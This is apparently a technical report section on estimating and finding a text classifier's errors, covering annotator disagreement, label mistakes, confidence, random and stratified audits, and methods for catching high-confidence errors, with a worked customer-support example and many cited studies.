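Suppose 64% of the company's staff would label the parcel complaint as billing and 36% as delivery. Predicting billing with a confidence of 0.64 would then be close to the best a model could do. A single checker would still mark that prediction wrong 36% of the time, and a majority of three checkers would do so 30% of the time.

For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each comment's dialect labeled it as sexist or not, and they disagreed on 31% of the test comments. Two fine-tuned language models and a prompted one, GPT-5.6 Terra, differed from the majority label on 30 to 45% of these contested comments and on 9 to 23% of the others. At the midpoints of these ranges, about half of all errors would be on contested comments.

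One of the three annotators disagrees with the majority on every contested comment, so a randomly chosen annotator would have an error rate of 33% on these comments. Many of a model's errors on them are therefore weak evidence of a fault in the model, but they can still show a bias if they all go in the same direction. The fine-tuned models tended to miss implied sexism, while GPT-5.6 Terra too often labeled comments such as religious advice on modesty as sexist.

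Confidence is a poor way to pick out the contested comments. For the models fine-tuned on majority labels, it separated contested comments from unanimous ones with an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.65. A simple classifier based on word counts reached about 0.59. Training on the share of votes instead of the majority label raised the fine-tuned models' AUROC by at most 0.04.

### Human disagreement and model confidence

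*Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez, 2025) tested the link between human disagreement and model uncertainty more broadly, with 29 models and three datasets. Twenty-four of the models were small versions of BERT, and five had about a billion parameters. The task in SNLI and MNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the task in DynaSent is to decide whether a sentence is positive, negative or neutral.

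The table gives the rank correlations between annotator disagreement and two measures taken from the models. The first is the average entropy of their probabilities. The second, from training dynamics, is how late in training the models settled on the majority label. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Dataset | Entropy, small models | Entropy, larger models | Late learning, small models | Late learning, larger models |
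|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| MNLI | −0.01 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| DynaSent | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

Most of the correlations are weak, and Mickus and colleagues conclude that annotator disagreement, training dynamics and model confidence are not linearly or monotonically related. In one comparison, the models' uncertainty was low for examples they classified correctly at an early layer and for examples most of them got wrong, and highest for those in between. The models also often agreed on a label when people were divided.

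The models made more errors on examples that annotators disagreed about. When an example that most models got wrong was paired with one that most got right, the first had more annotator disagreement in 58 to 72% of pairs, depending on the dataset and the group of models. All the models were small and none was tuned individually, so more accurate models might match human disagreement better.

*Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* (2024) found a robust correlation between annotator agreement and model confidence on three datasets of subjective judgements, which seems to contradict this. But the paper measured the model's confidence in the majority label, not in the label it predicted. A model that is 99% sure of a wrong answer therefore gets a low confidence score, and a company can't compute this score for a message that nobody has labelled.

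Different kinds of ambiguity can also have opposite effects on confidence. According to *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a language model spreads its probability across answers when a question has several valid ones, so its confidence can be low even when its answer is right. The parcel complaint resembles this case. When the question itself is unclear, the model may settle on one reading and give an answer with high confidence. This could happen with "Please cancel it", which might refer to an order or a subscription.

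Ambiguous inputs make confidence less useful for finding errors. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) used factual questions to test six uncertainty scores, including one based on the maximum softmax probability. Uncertainty tracked the error rate strongly on unambiguous questions but only weakly on ambiguous ones. Combining the scores with a separate estimate of ambiguity improved the ranking of errors. They did not test classification.

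Comparing several models may be a better way to find ambiguous messages. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared labels from 13 language models and found that the models disagreed much more on texts that people also disagreed about. But in the experiments by Mickus and colleagues, disagreement among the models was only weakly related to human disagreement, so the company would need to test this method on its own messages.

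### Label mistakes among confident predictions

Suppose a model makes 5,000 predictions with confidence above 0.99. The model is wrong on 10 of them (0.2%), and the reference labels are wrong on 50 (1%). If the two kinds of mistake are independent, the predictions and labels disagree about 60 times, and about 50 of those are label mistakes. The model appears to be wrong on 1.2% of these predictions, six times its real error rate.

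With two classes, a model error rate of m and a label error rate of l, the share of disagreements caused by wrong labels is

l(1 − m) / (l(1 − m) + m(1 − l))

If 1% of labels are wrong, the share of apparent model errors that are actually labelling errors is 83% when the model is wrong 0.2% of the time, 10% when it is wrong 8% of the time, and 1.5% when it is wrong 40% of the time. The last figure is probably too low in practice, because people mislabel hard messages more often.

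A label error rate of 1% is not high for a published dataset. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. They used a model's probabilities to flag labels that looked wrong, then showed each flagged example to five paid workers. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

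| Dataset | Examples checked | Label counted as wrong | Majority chose the model's label instead | Estimated share of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | 93 | 82 | 22 | 1.1% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 1,310 | 725 | 173 | 2.9% |
| Amazon reviews | 1,000 | 732 | 302 | 3.9% |

For most of the film reviews counted as label errors, the workers didn't reach a majority for any answer, so many of these reviews may be ambiguous. Only 173 of the 25,000 reviews (0.7%) had a clear majority for the opposite label. But the workers saw only flagged examples, so they could not find wrong labels that the model had missed.

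Newer studies of language data find higher rates. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) examined four datasets for judging whether a text is consistent with a source. They averaged the probabilities of four language models and had two experts recheck every example where the models' combined answer differed from the label. They found that between 6% and 21% of the labels were wrong.

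In one example, the source calls Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the text to be judged reads "She is the nominee in 2016." The original label was "inconsistent". The models gave "consistent" a probability of 0.98, and the experts also chose "consistent".

Slightly under half of all the disagreements were label mistakes, but the share rose above two thirds when the models' confidence was above 95%, as the arithmetic predicts. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) also found that 13 of 31 apparent errors by GPT-4o, and 10 of 35 by o3-mini, were annotators' mistakes.

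Banking77, the collection of bank customers' requests, is closer to the company's task. Ying and Thomas (2022), in *Label Errors in BANKING77*, used two automated methods to flag more than 1,400 of the 10,003 training labels (14%) as possibly wrong. The real error rate could be much lower, because automated methods also flag correct labels. Workers confirmed only 51% of the candidate errors that Northcutt and colleagues flagged.

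Label mistakes don't always explain most errors, though. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned a decision model to sort support requests and answer similar questions about messages. A second labeller disagreed with 37 of the 1,065 test labels. The model was wrong on 40% of those 37 and 12% of the rest, so only about 15 of its 140 errors were on disputed labels. Label mistakes would have to be far more common to explain most errors at this model's 13% error rate than at a rate of 0.2%. One language model wrote and labelled the test messages and another was the second labeller, so people might have disputed more of the labels.

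### Mistakes that the model and the labels share

A wrong label can also hide a model error, because a model that has learned the same mistake will produce the same label. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) reviewed all 400,000 scanned documents in a collection with 16 categories, such as letters, invoices and résumés, and found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong. Yet the best published model matches 98.8% of the test labels.

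If the test labels are wrong as often as the rest, 10.5% of the time, this model must repeat the wrong label on at least 9.3% of the documents. Its error rate would then be at least 9.3%, not 1.2%. That conclusion depends on how the categories are defined, and Larson and Leach had to write their own definitions because the original collection had none.

Nahum and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuned models learn such labelling mistakes. After experts corrected the test labels, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%, while that of a fine-tuned DeBERTa model fell from 76% to 73%. The DeBERTa model had been trained on uncorrected labels of the same kind, and GPT-4 had not. However, the comparison probably favours GPT-4, because it was one of the four models used to choose which labels to recheck, and the experts never looked at labels that the models as a group agreed with.

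### A checker's mistakes on hard messages

Checkers are most likely to make mistakes on the messages that confidence-based checking selects. Suppose they read the 500 messages the model is least confident about and replace its label whenever they disagree. If the model has labelled 200 of these wrongly and each message has two plausible labels, a checker's mistake either leaves one of the 200 wrong labels in place or makes one of the 300 correct labels wrong.

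| Checker's error rate | Disagreements | Errors fixed | New errors | Net improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 10% | 210 | 180 | 30 | 150 |
| 25% | 225 | 150 | 75 | 75 |

As the checking gets worse, the apparent yield rises from 40% to 45%, while the benefit falls by more than half. The net improvement per check is the true yield minus the checker's error rate. For the 5,000 predictions above 0.99, the true yield is 0.2% and the checker's error rate is 1%, so staff who replaced labels after a single reading would fix about 10 errors and add about 50.

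Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, studied a related problem in training. Uy used logistic regression on three tabular datasets of tumours, banknotes and telescope signals. Starting from 20 correct labels, the program chose up to 100 more examples to label, either at random or by uncertainty sampling, which picks the examples the model is least confident about first. Uy then corrupted up to 30% of the labels on average, either uniformly or mostly on difficult examples.

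With correct labels, uncertainty sampling improved average accuracy during training by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points. On the tumour data, corrupting the labels of mainly difficult examples reduced this advantage more than uniform corruption did at six of the eight noise levels. There was no such effect on the other two datasets, and the average advantage never fell below zero. This is mildly reassuring for a company that wants to retrain its model on checked messages, but the experiment did not use text or human labellers, and it did not test error finding.

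### Measuring yield with better labels

The simplest precaution is to have someone else reread every example where the model and the reference label disagree, without knowing which label came from the model. Nahum and colleagues' experts did this with the examples in random order and both earlier labels hidden.

Rereading only the disagreements biases the result in the model's favour, because it can remove apparent errors but never add any. Readers should therefore also recheck a sample of the agreements. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a project that selected about twice as many disagreements as agreements for relabelling. Since agreements are far more common overall, each one in such a sample needs more weight in any estimate of the overall error rate.

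Recording more than one label per message helps separate mistakes from ambiguity. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found that the chance of a labelling error varied much more between documents than between labellers, so extra labellers are probably most useful on messages where the first two disagree.

Votes alone can't show whether a minority label is a mistake or a reasonable reading. For *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had annotators explain each label they gave to 500 pairs of sentences, then judge whether each explanation made sense. A label with a valid explanation counts as legitimate variation even if few people chose it. GPT-4 was the best automatic method for finding the mistakes, but did worse than people.

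Keeping the separate votes also matters for calibration. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites an argument that calibration error is ill-defined when annotators genuinely disagree, because there is no single correct label. If every message were like the parcel complaint, a confidence of 0.64 in billing would match the share of staff who choose it. But the majority label would always be billing, so the same confidence would look 0.36 too low when measured against that label.

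Suppose two more people read each message on which the model and the first reader disagree. If both reject the model's label, it counts as a model error. If both accept it, the first reader made a mistake. If they split, the message is contested. The company can then report yield before and after these corrections.

| | 500 least confident | 5,000 above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements at first reading | 200 | 60 |
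| Model errors | 130 | 10 |
| Contested messages | 50 | 0 |
| First reader's mistakes | 20 | 50 |
| Yield before correction | 40% | 1.2% |
| Yield after correction | 26% | 0.2% |

If contested messages count as errors, the corrected yield for the least confident group is 36%, so the report should state how it counts them. Correction lowers both yields in this example, but it makes confidence look better at separating errors from correct predictions. The ratio of the least confident group's yield to the most confident group's rises from 33 to 130.

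## Counting and finding the errors above the threshold

After the company checks the 500 messages with the lowest confidence, 9,500 remain unread, with about 600 errors among them. Staff can estimate the number of errors by reading a random sample of the unread messages. Finding most of the errors is much harder because it requires some signal other than confidence.

### Counting with a random audit

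Suppose staff read 300 of the 9,500 messages at random and find 19 errors. The error rate in the sample is 6.3%, so the estimate for all 9,500 is 9,500 × 19/300, or about 600. For a share p measured with n checks, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

which here is 2.8 percentage points, or about 260 messages. The unread messages therefore contain roughly 340 to 860 errors. The Wilson interval, a slightly more complicated formula that works better when errors are few, gives about 390 to 920.

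The audit also gives estimates of recall and lift for the first 500 checks. Those checks found 200 errors, so their recall is 37% if 340 errors remain and 19% if 860 remain. Their lift is between 3.8 and 7.4. Halving the margin of error would take an audit four times as large.

A sample with no errors doesn't prove that none remain. If a share p of the messages are wrong, the chance that 300 random ones include no errors is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/300, or 1%, so the 9,500 messages could still contain about 95 errors. This approximation, known as the rule of three, also works for other sample sizes. After 100 checks without an error, the upper limit on p is about 3%, or 285 errors.

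These margins assume that the readers make no mistakes. A reader who gets 1% of messages wrong would add nearly three false errors to the sample of 300, which would raise the estimate by about 90. The audit therefore needs the same second readings as any other check.

A random audit finds errors slowly, about one for every 16 messages checked. It can also miss rare errors completely. If the model is wrong on 10 of 5,000 predictions with confidence above 0.99, a random sample of 300 of those predictions will miss all 10 errors more than half the time.

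### Stratified samples and weights

In stratified sampling, staff divide the messages into groups, draw a separate random sample from each, and scale each result up to the size of its group. This helps if they already suspect where the errors are. In an earlier example, the model was wrong on 200 of 300 messages about deliveries that the courier had cancelled. If staff suspect that the model makes errors on these messages, they could divide their 300 audit checks as follows.

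| Group | Messages | Audited | Errors found | Weight per error | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence 0.60, still unread | 500 | 44 | 18 | 11.4 | 205 |
| Cancelled deliveries | 300 | 25 | 17 | 12.0 | 204 |
| All others | 8,700 | 231 | 5 | 37.7 | 188 |
| Total | 9,500 | 300 | 40 | | 597 |

The weight is the inverse of the chance of selection. A message in the first group has a 44 in 500 chance of being read, so each error found there stands for 500/44, or about 11.4, errors. The Hansen-Hurwitz estimator uses the same weighting for sampling by risk.

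The stratified audit reduces the margin from 260 errors to about 190. A simple random audit would need about 560 checks to match that margin. The stratified audit also found 40 errors instead of 19.

The margin is smallest when the number of checks in each group is proportional to the group's size times √(p(1 − p)), where p is its error rate. Large groups and groups with error rates near 50% get the most checks. Staff have to guess the error rates in advance, but a bad guess widens the margin without biasing the estimate. Dividing the messages by confidence alone would help much less here, reducing the margin only to about 240, because most of the uncertainty is about the large confident group.

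Every message must have some chance of selection, and staff must set the chances before they start reading. The chances shouldn't be too small, because one error in a message that was very unlikely to be selected can then dominate the estimate. With a minimum chance of 1%, no error found can count as more than 100 errors.

### Aiming for a target error rate

Some recent methods use audits to decide how much to check. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, adjust a confidence threshold as predictions arrive, so that the share of errors that go unchecked (1 minus the recall) stays close to a target α.

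1. Check every prediction below the threshold.
2. Check each prediction above it with a small fixed probability γ.
3. After finding an error below the threshold, lower the threshold by ηα, where η is a chosen step size.
4. After finding an error above the threshold, raise the threshold by η(1 − γ − α)/γ.

Suppose the company wants at most a quarter of the errors to escape, spot-checks 5% of confident predictions, and uses a step size of 0.01. Each error found below the threshold lowers the threshold by 0.0025, and each error found above it raises it by 0.14. The second step is much larger because an error found by a 5% spot check stands for about 20 errors.

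The guarantee needs no assumptions about the messages or the quality of the confidence scores. If the scores are useless, staff simply end up checking more. It does assume that the checkers are always right, and it is weak when errors are few. The expected share that escapes can differ from the target by up to

(1/η + 1/γ) / number of errors

With 800 errors, the difference is at most 0.15, so the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 40%. With 8,000 errors, the difference is at most 0.015. A larger step size lowers this limit but makes the threshold vary more. At a step size of 0.1, one confident error would raise the threshold by 1.4, and staff would then have to read every message until they had found dozens more errors.

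Gibbs and colleagues tested three versions of the method on safety screening, interview coding, and text and image labelling. The share of errors they missed was generally close to the target. Two versions slightly exceeded the target on a set of 1,361 model responses, which contained only about 290 errors.

Meeting a recall target can require a great deal of reading when many errors have high confidence. To miss only a quarter of the errors in the two-level pool, staff must find 600. The 1,000 messages at 0.60 contain 400 of these, and staff would have to read half of the other 9,000 to find 200 more. They would read 5,500 messages in total, compared with 7,500 if they read at random. Another version of the method limits unchecked errors as a share of all messages, which also works when errors are rare. A limit of 5% would leave 500 errors in this pool, and staff could meet it by reading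 about 750 messages.

*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that instead limits the expected share of wrong labels among those the company accepts without a check. The method starts with a small random sample that people have labelled. For each new prediction, it calculates roughly what share of the model's errors in the sample had higher confidence. A small share is evidence that the new prediction is right. A standard procedure for testing many hypotheses at once then sets the cutoff, adjusted for the model's error rate.

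With a target of 5% on difficult mathematics problems, 4.7% of the accepted answers were wrong, compared with 11.3% for another method. The guarantee holds on average over many samples, so the error rate in a single batch can exceed the target. It also requires the sample and the new messages to come from the same source, so a company that changes its web form would need a new sample.

Neither method identifies which confident predictions are wrong. In the two-level pool, Huang and colleagues' method could accept all 9,000 messages with confidence 0.956 for a target error rate of 5%, since 4.4% of them are wrong. For a target of 4%, it would accept almost none, because no part of the confident group looks safer than the rest.

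### Using what people know

A search for confident errors should find more errors than the model's confidence predicts. In *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020) therefore judge searches by Maurer and Bennette's standardized discovery ratio. They first correct the model's confidence by temperature scaling, so that a high ratio is less likely to come from general overconfidence.

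#### Consistency rules

One approach is to write short programs that flag suspicious outputs based on what can't be true, as Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) did in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*. One program flags a car that briefly disappears from a video and then returns. Another flags a heart-rhythm classifier that switches from one diagnosis to another and back within 30 seconds, since medical guidelines require a longer signal for a diagnosis.

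Each rule took at most 60 lines of code. For each rule, Kang and colleagues checked 50 random flagged examples and found that the model was wrong on 88 to 100% of them. Some of the errors in the video task were at about the 94th percentile of confidence, so a search by low confidence would have reached them almost last. With only 50 examples per rule, a measured rate of 88% could mean a true rate anywhere from 76% to 94%. These rates also don't show how many errors the rules missed.

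These tests used video, sensor data and heart recordings, but the company could write similar rules for text. It could flag a message labelled as a cancellation if the order system shows that the courier cancelled the delivery, or if the customer's next message asks when the parcel will arrive. Rules like these can find errors caused by a misleading word, however confident the model is. They need information from outside the message, and they find only errors that someone has thought to look for.

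#### Rating the model's words

People can also look for misleading words directly. Liu, Guo and Mahmud (2021), in *When and Why does a Model Fail?*, did this with a model that classifies the sentiment of tweets:

1. Remove each word from the training examples that contain it, and measure how much the model's probabilities change on average.
2. Show people the 2,000 most influential positive and negative words, with a definition, and ask whether they agree with the direction the model has learned.
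3. For each new prediction, calculate how much of the evidence for it comes from words that people rejected.

People rejected 161 words. The model had learned that "panera", the name of a restaurant chain, was positive and that "netflix" was negative. It labelled "Panera gives me diarrhea" as positive, and 93% of the support for that label came from "panera". In "Panera is good", only half of the support came from that word, so the prediction looked less suspicious.

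Collecting about 10,000 ratings took only an hour. The table compares the yield of this method with that of checking the least confident predictions.

| Predictions checked | Low confidence | Rejected words |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71% | 82% |
| 200 | 69% | 81% |
| 300 | 69% | 75% |
| 400 | 69% | 70% |

The model was only 46% accurate, so random checks would yield errors about 54% of the time. In the first 100 checks, the lift was 1.5 for rejected words and 1.3 for low confidence. The 11-point difference in yield could be due to chance, but the difference over 200 checks is harder to explain that way. By 400 checks, the advantage of using rejected words had almost disappeared, partly because only 455 predictions had any net support from rejected words.

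The two methods find different errors. At the strictest setting, about 40% of the errors found through rejected words had a confidence above 0.7. The rejected-word method suits words that shouldn't influence the label. It wouldn't catch an error on "Not a waste of time", because people would agree that "waste" is a negative word.

### Learning from earlier checks

The method of Lakkaraju and colleagues relies on the tendency of confident errors to cluster, and needs no access to the model's internals or training data. It divides the confident predictions into groups with similar features and confidence, and describes each group by a simple pattern, such as the presence of certain words. It first checks one prediction from each group. It then repeatedly checks another prediction from the group with the highest score, which is the average result of the group's checks so far plus a bonus that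 is larger for groups with few checks. The bonus keeps the search from abandoning a group just because one check found no error.

The groups concentrated the errors better than random groups did. On photographs of cats and dogs, with white and brown dogs missing from the training data, the full search did better than checking photographs at random, checking the least confident predictions above 0.65, or checking photographs unlike the training data. It soon checked every photograph in a small group of white chihuahuas, which the model misclassified as cats, and spent little time on real white cats.

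A simpler version shows how much the company might gain. Suppose its 9,000 confident messages fall into 30 groups of 300, and one group consists of the messages about cancelled deliveries. Staff read five messages from each group, or 150 in total. In the cancelled-delivery group, they would expect to find about three errors and would have about a 95% chance of finding at least two. In any other group, two errors would be very unlikely. If staff then read the other 295 messages about cancelled deliveries, they would find about 200 errors in 445 checks overall. If they instead checked 445 confident messages at random, they would find about 20.

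This advantage disappears if the groups don't match the cause of the errors. If the same 400 errors were spread evenly over all 30 groups, each group would have an error rate of 4.4%, and the first checks would be uninformative. Lakkaraju and colleagues state both conditions, that errors must cluster and that the available features must be able to describe the clusters. Single words could describe the cancelled deliveries, but couldn't easily describe sarcasm.

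As Maurer and Bennette's criticism implies, the threshold of 0.65 also needs changing. The company could start counting errors at its own threshold instead, or count only errors beyond the number the model's confidence predicts.

### Looking inside the model

Several methods reorder the predictions by using features, the internal numbers from which a classifier computes its logits. They need no further human labels.

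#### Switching off features

In *FAST*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) argue that some confident errors come from features that matter little to correct predictions but still add noise. For each class, they switch off one feature at a time and measure how much this lowers the model's average confidence on training examples that it classifies correctly and confidently. They mark the features with the smallest effect as noise. For each new input, they switch off the noisy features for the predicted class and recalculate the confidence, which should fall for a confident error that depended on those features.

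This raised the average APFD across eight models from 83.0% to 85.4% on ordinary test images. The average position of the errors moved from about 17% of the way down the list to about 15%. The computation took around two minutes per 10,000 images, mostly for a one-time measurement of the features.

A later comparison by Li and colleagues did not reproduce the gain.

| Test data | Plain confidence | FAST |
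|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 77.1% | 76.8% |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 86.9% | 80.6% |
| News articles, fine-tuned BERT | 85.1% | 84.8% |
| Encyclopedia entries, fine-tuned BERT | 90.7% | 90.4% |

FAST requires someone to choose a layer and the share of features to switch off, so different models or settings may explain the conflict. For a fine-tuned language model, there is little reason to expect an improvement without tuning these settings. FAST also can't correct for a shortcut that usually works. For example, a feature that responds to "waste" contributes a lot to negative predictions that are correct, so FAST would leave it on.

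#### Ambiguity and atypicality

Li and colleagues' own method, described earlier, gives each input one score for its closeness to a rival class (ambiguity) and one for its distance from the predicted class (atypicality). After putting both on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1, they usually combine them as

0.8 × ambiguity + 0.2 × atypicality

The second score, atypicality, helps with inputs that resemble no known class. For example, the model classifies the earlier message about resetting a password as billing with 0.997 confidence. The message's ambiguity is low because no other class is close, but its atypicality is high because few billing messages are close either. The high atypicality moves the message up the list, though probably not to the top, since ambiguity has four times the weight. In tests, a mixture of the two scores typically did better than either alone.

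The method needs the training data and the model's internal features. It took about two minutes for 7,600 news articles and 19 minutes for 70,000 encyclopedia entries. It would probably miss "Please cancel my Plus" because it closely resembles real requests to cancel. It might also miss messages about cancelled deliveries if the model represents them almost the same way as customers' cancellations.

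APFD is calculated over the whole list, so the gains reported for both methods may come partly from errors that already had fairly low confidence. A company that wants to find errors made with confidence above 0.95 should test the new ordering only on predictions above that threshold.

### Running the model again

Another option is to run the model several times and look for disagreement. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested this on Apple's on-device language model of about 3 billion parameters. Developers can't see its token probabilities, so the audit used the confidence written in the model's answers. This confidence was almost always about 99%, and its AUROC on factual questions was 0.47, no better than chance.

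Agreement among five sampled answers was more useful, with an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia questions and 0.79 on school mathematics. When the model withheld answers on which its samples disagreed, it confidently answered only 2.6% of questions with a false premise, down from 75%.

On factual questions, accuracy among the answers given rose from 43% to 83%, but the model answered only 28% of the 103 questions, or about 29.

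| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers given | 24 | 5 | 29 |
| Answers withheld | 20 | 54 | 74 |

This method of choosing answers to check has a recall of 92% and a yield of 73%. The lift is only 1.3 because the model answered 57% of all the questions wrong. The method also requires running the model five times per question.

Repeated sampling adds little for a classifier that outputs a label straight away. If the label has a probability of 0.993, five samples will all agree about 97% of the time, which can be calculated from the probability without sampling. Repeated sampling can help when the model writes out its reasoning first, or when no probabilities are available. It can find errors that the model makes only some of the time, but not errors that appear in every sample.

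Bennette and colleagues look for a different kind of instability by altering an image's pixels until the model's prediction changes. They first check the images that needed less change than others with similar confidence. They found errors at a higher rate than confidence predicts. The method requires running the model many times per image and is hard to transfer to text, where words can't change gradually. It also targets fragile predictions, but many confident errors on text are stable.

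#### Asking the model to check itself

A model can sometimes recognise its own wrong answer when shown it again. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, had Gemma 3 27B answer about 7,200 trivia questions, showed it each answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. The model accepted 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones.

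The model was wrong on 24.5% of the questions. It rejected about 9% of all its answers, and about 84% of those were wrong, which gives a recall of 32% and a lift of 3.4. Token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.76 for the same errors. If the token-probability scores for right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, about 64% of the least confident 9% of answers would be wrong.

The self-check could also catch confident errors. Among the wrong answers, token probabilities did not predict which ones the model would reject (AUROC 0.48), so the self-check seems to have caught errors with high token probabilities about as often as those with low ones.

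Kumaran and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, at the line break just after the answer. Among wrong answers, it predicted whether the model would reject its own answer with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.72 for the best combination of outward signals. Because the probe predicts the model's verdict rather than whether the answer is correct, even a perfect probe would miss the 68% of errors that the model accepts.

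The main findings held for Qwen 2.5 7B and for a classification task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. A company with access to activations could instead train a probe on its own labelled errors, but it would need a fair number of them. The easiest errors to find are those the model has the knowledge to recognise. If the model has never learned what Plus is, neither a second look nor a probe is likely to help.

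### Splitting the budget

Suppose the company can check 800 messages. It can divide the checks among flagged messages, which have low confidence; a random sample of the rest; and a targeted group that a rule or an earlier check has made suspicious. The table shows three ways to do this in the running example, where the targeted group is the 300 messages about cancelled deliveries. It also shows the results if the suspicion is mistaken and the group's error rate is no higher than that of other confident messages.

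| Flagged | Random | Targeted | Errors found, suspicion right | Errors found, suspicion wrong | Margin on errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0 | 0 | 320 | 320 | no estimate |
| 500 | 300 | 0 | 219 | 219 | ±260 |
| 450 | 150 | 200 | 323 | 199 | ±380 |

Moving 300 checks from flagged messages to a random audit means finding about 100 fewer errors. Doing so is worthwhile if the audit's result would change a decision, such as whether to retrain the model or what error rate to report to a client. If a rough estimate is enough, 150 random checks may be sufficient.

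In the third row, the targeted checks make up for the smaller audit only if the suspicion is right. Staff can find out from the first 20 of the 200 messages. If those contain about 13 errors, staff should continue, and if they contain one, staff should go back to the flagged messages. An hour of reading flagged messages finds about 24 errors, so a rule that takes an hour to write should help staff find at least 24 extra errors.

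Starting with part of the random audit makes sense because its result can guide the rest. Based on the confidence scores, staff should find about 19 errors in 300 random unflagged messages, though anything from 11 to 27 would be consistent with the scores. If they find 40, the model is overconfident, and those errors are a good place to look for patterns. If they find 19, the average may still hide a group like the cancelled deliveries, so a few targeted checks are still worthwhile.

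When choosing training data, Kang and colleagues pick a quarter of each labelling round at random from examples that their rules have already flagged. These picks keep any one rule from dominating but can't reveal errors that every rule misses. The company's random sample should instead come from all the unflagged messages. Staff should count errors from targeted checks separately and apply the audit's error rate only to messages outside the targeted group.

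The best way to split the checks changes as the work goes on. Once staff have read all 1,000 messages at 0.60 confidence, further checks by confidence find errors in only 4.4% of messages, down from 40%. If a message is worth reading only when its chance of error is above 5%, staff should use any remaining checks on suspicious groups and a small random sample. After a change such as a new delivery option, the old audit results no longer apply to incoming messages, so staff should check a new random sample first.
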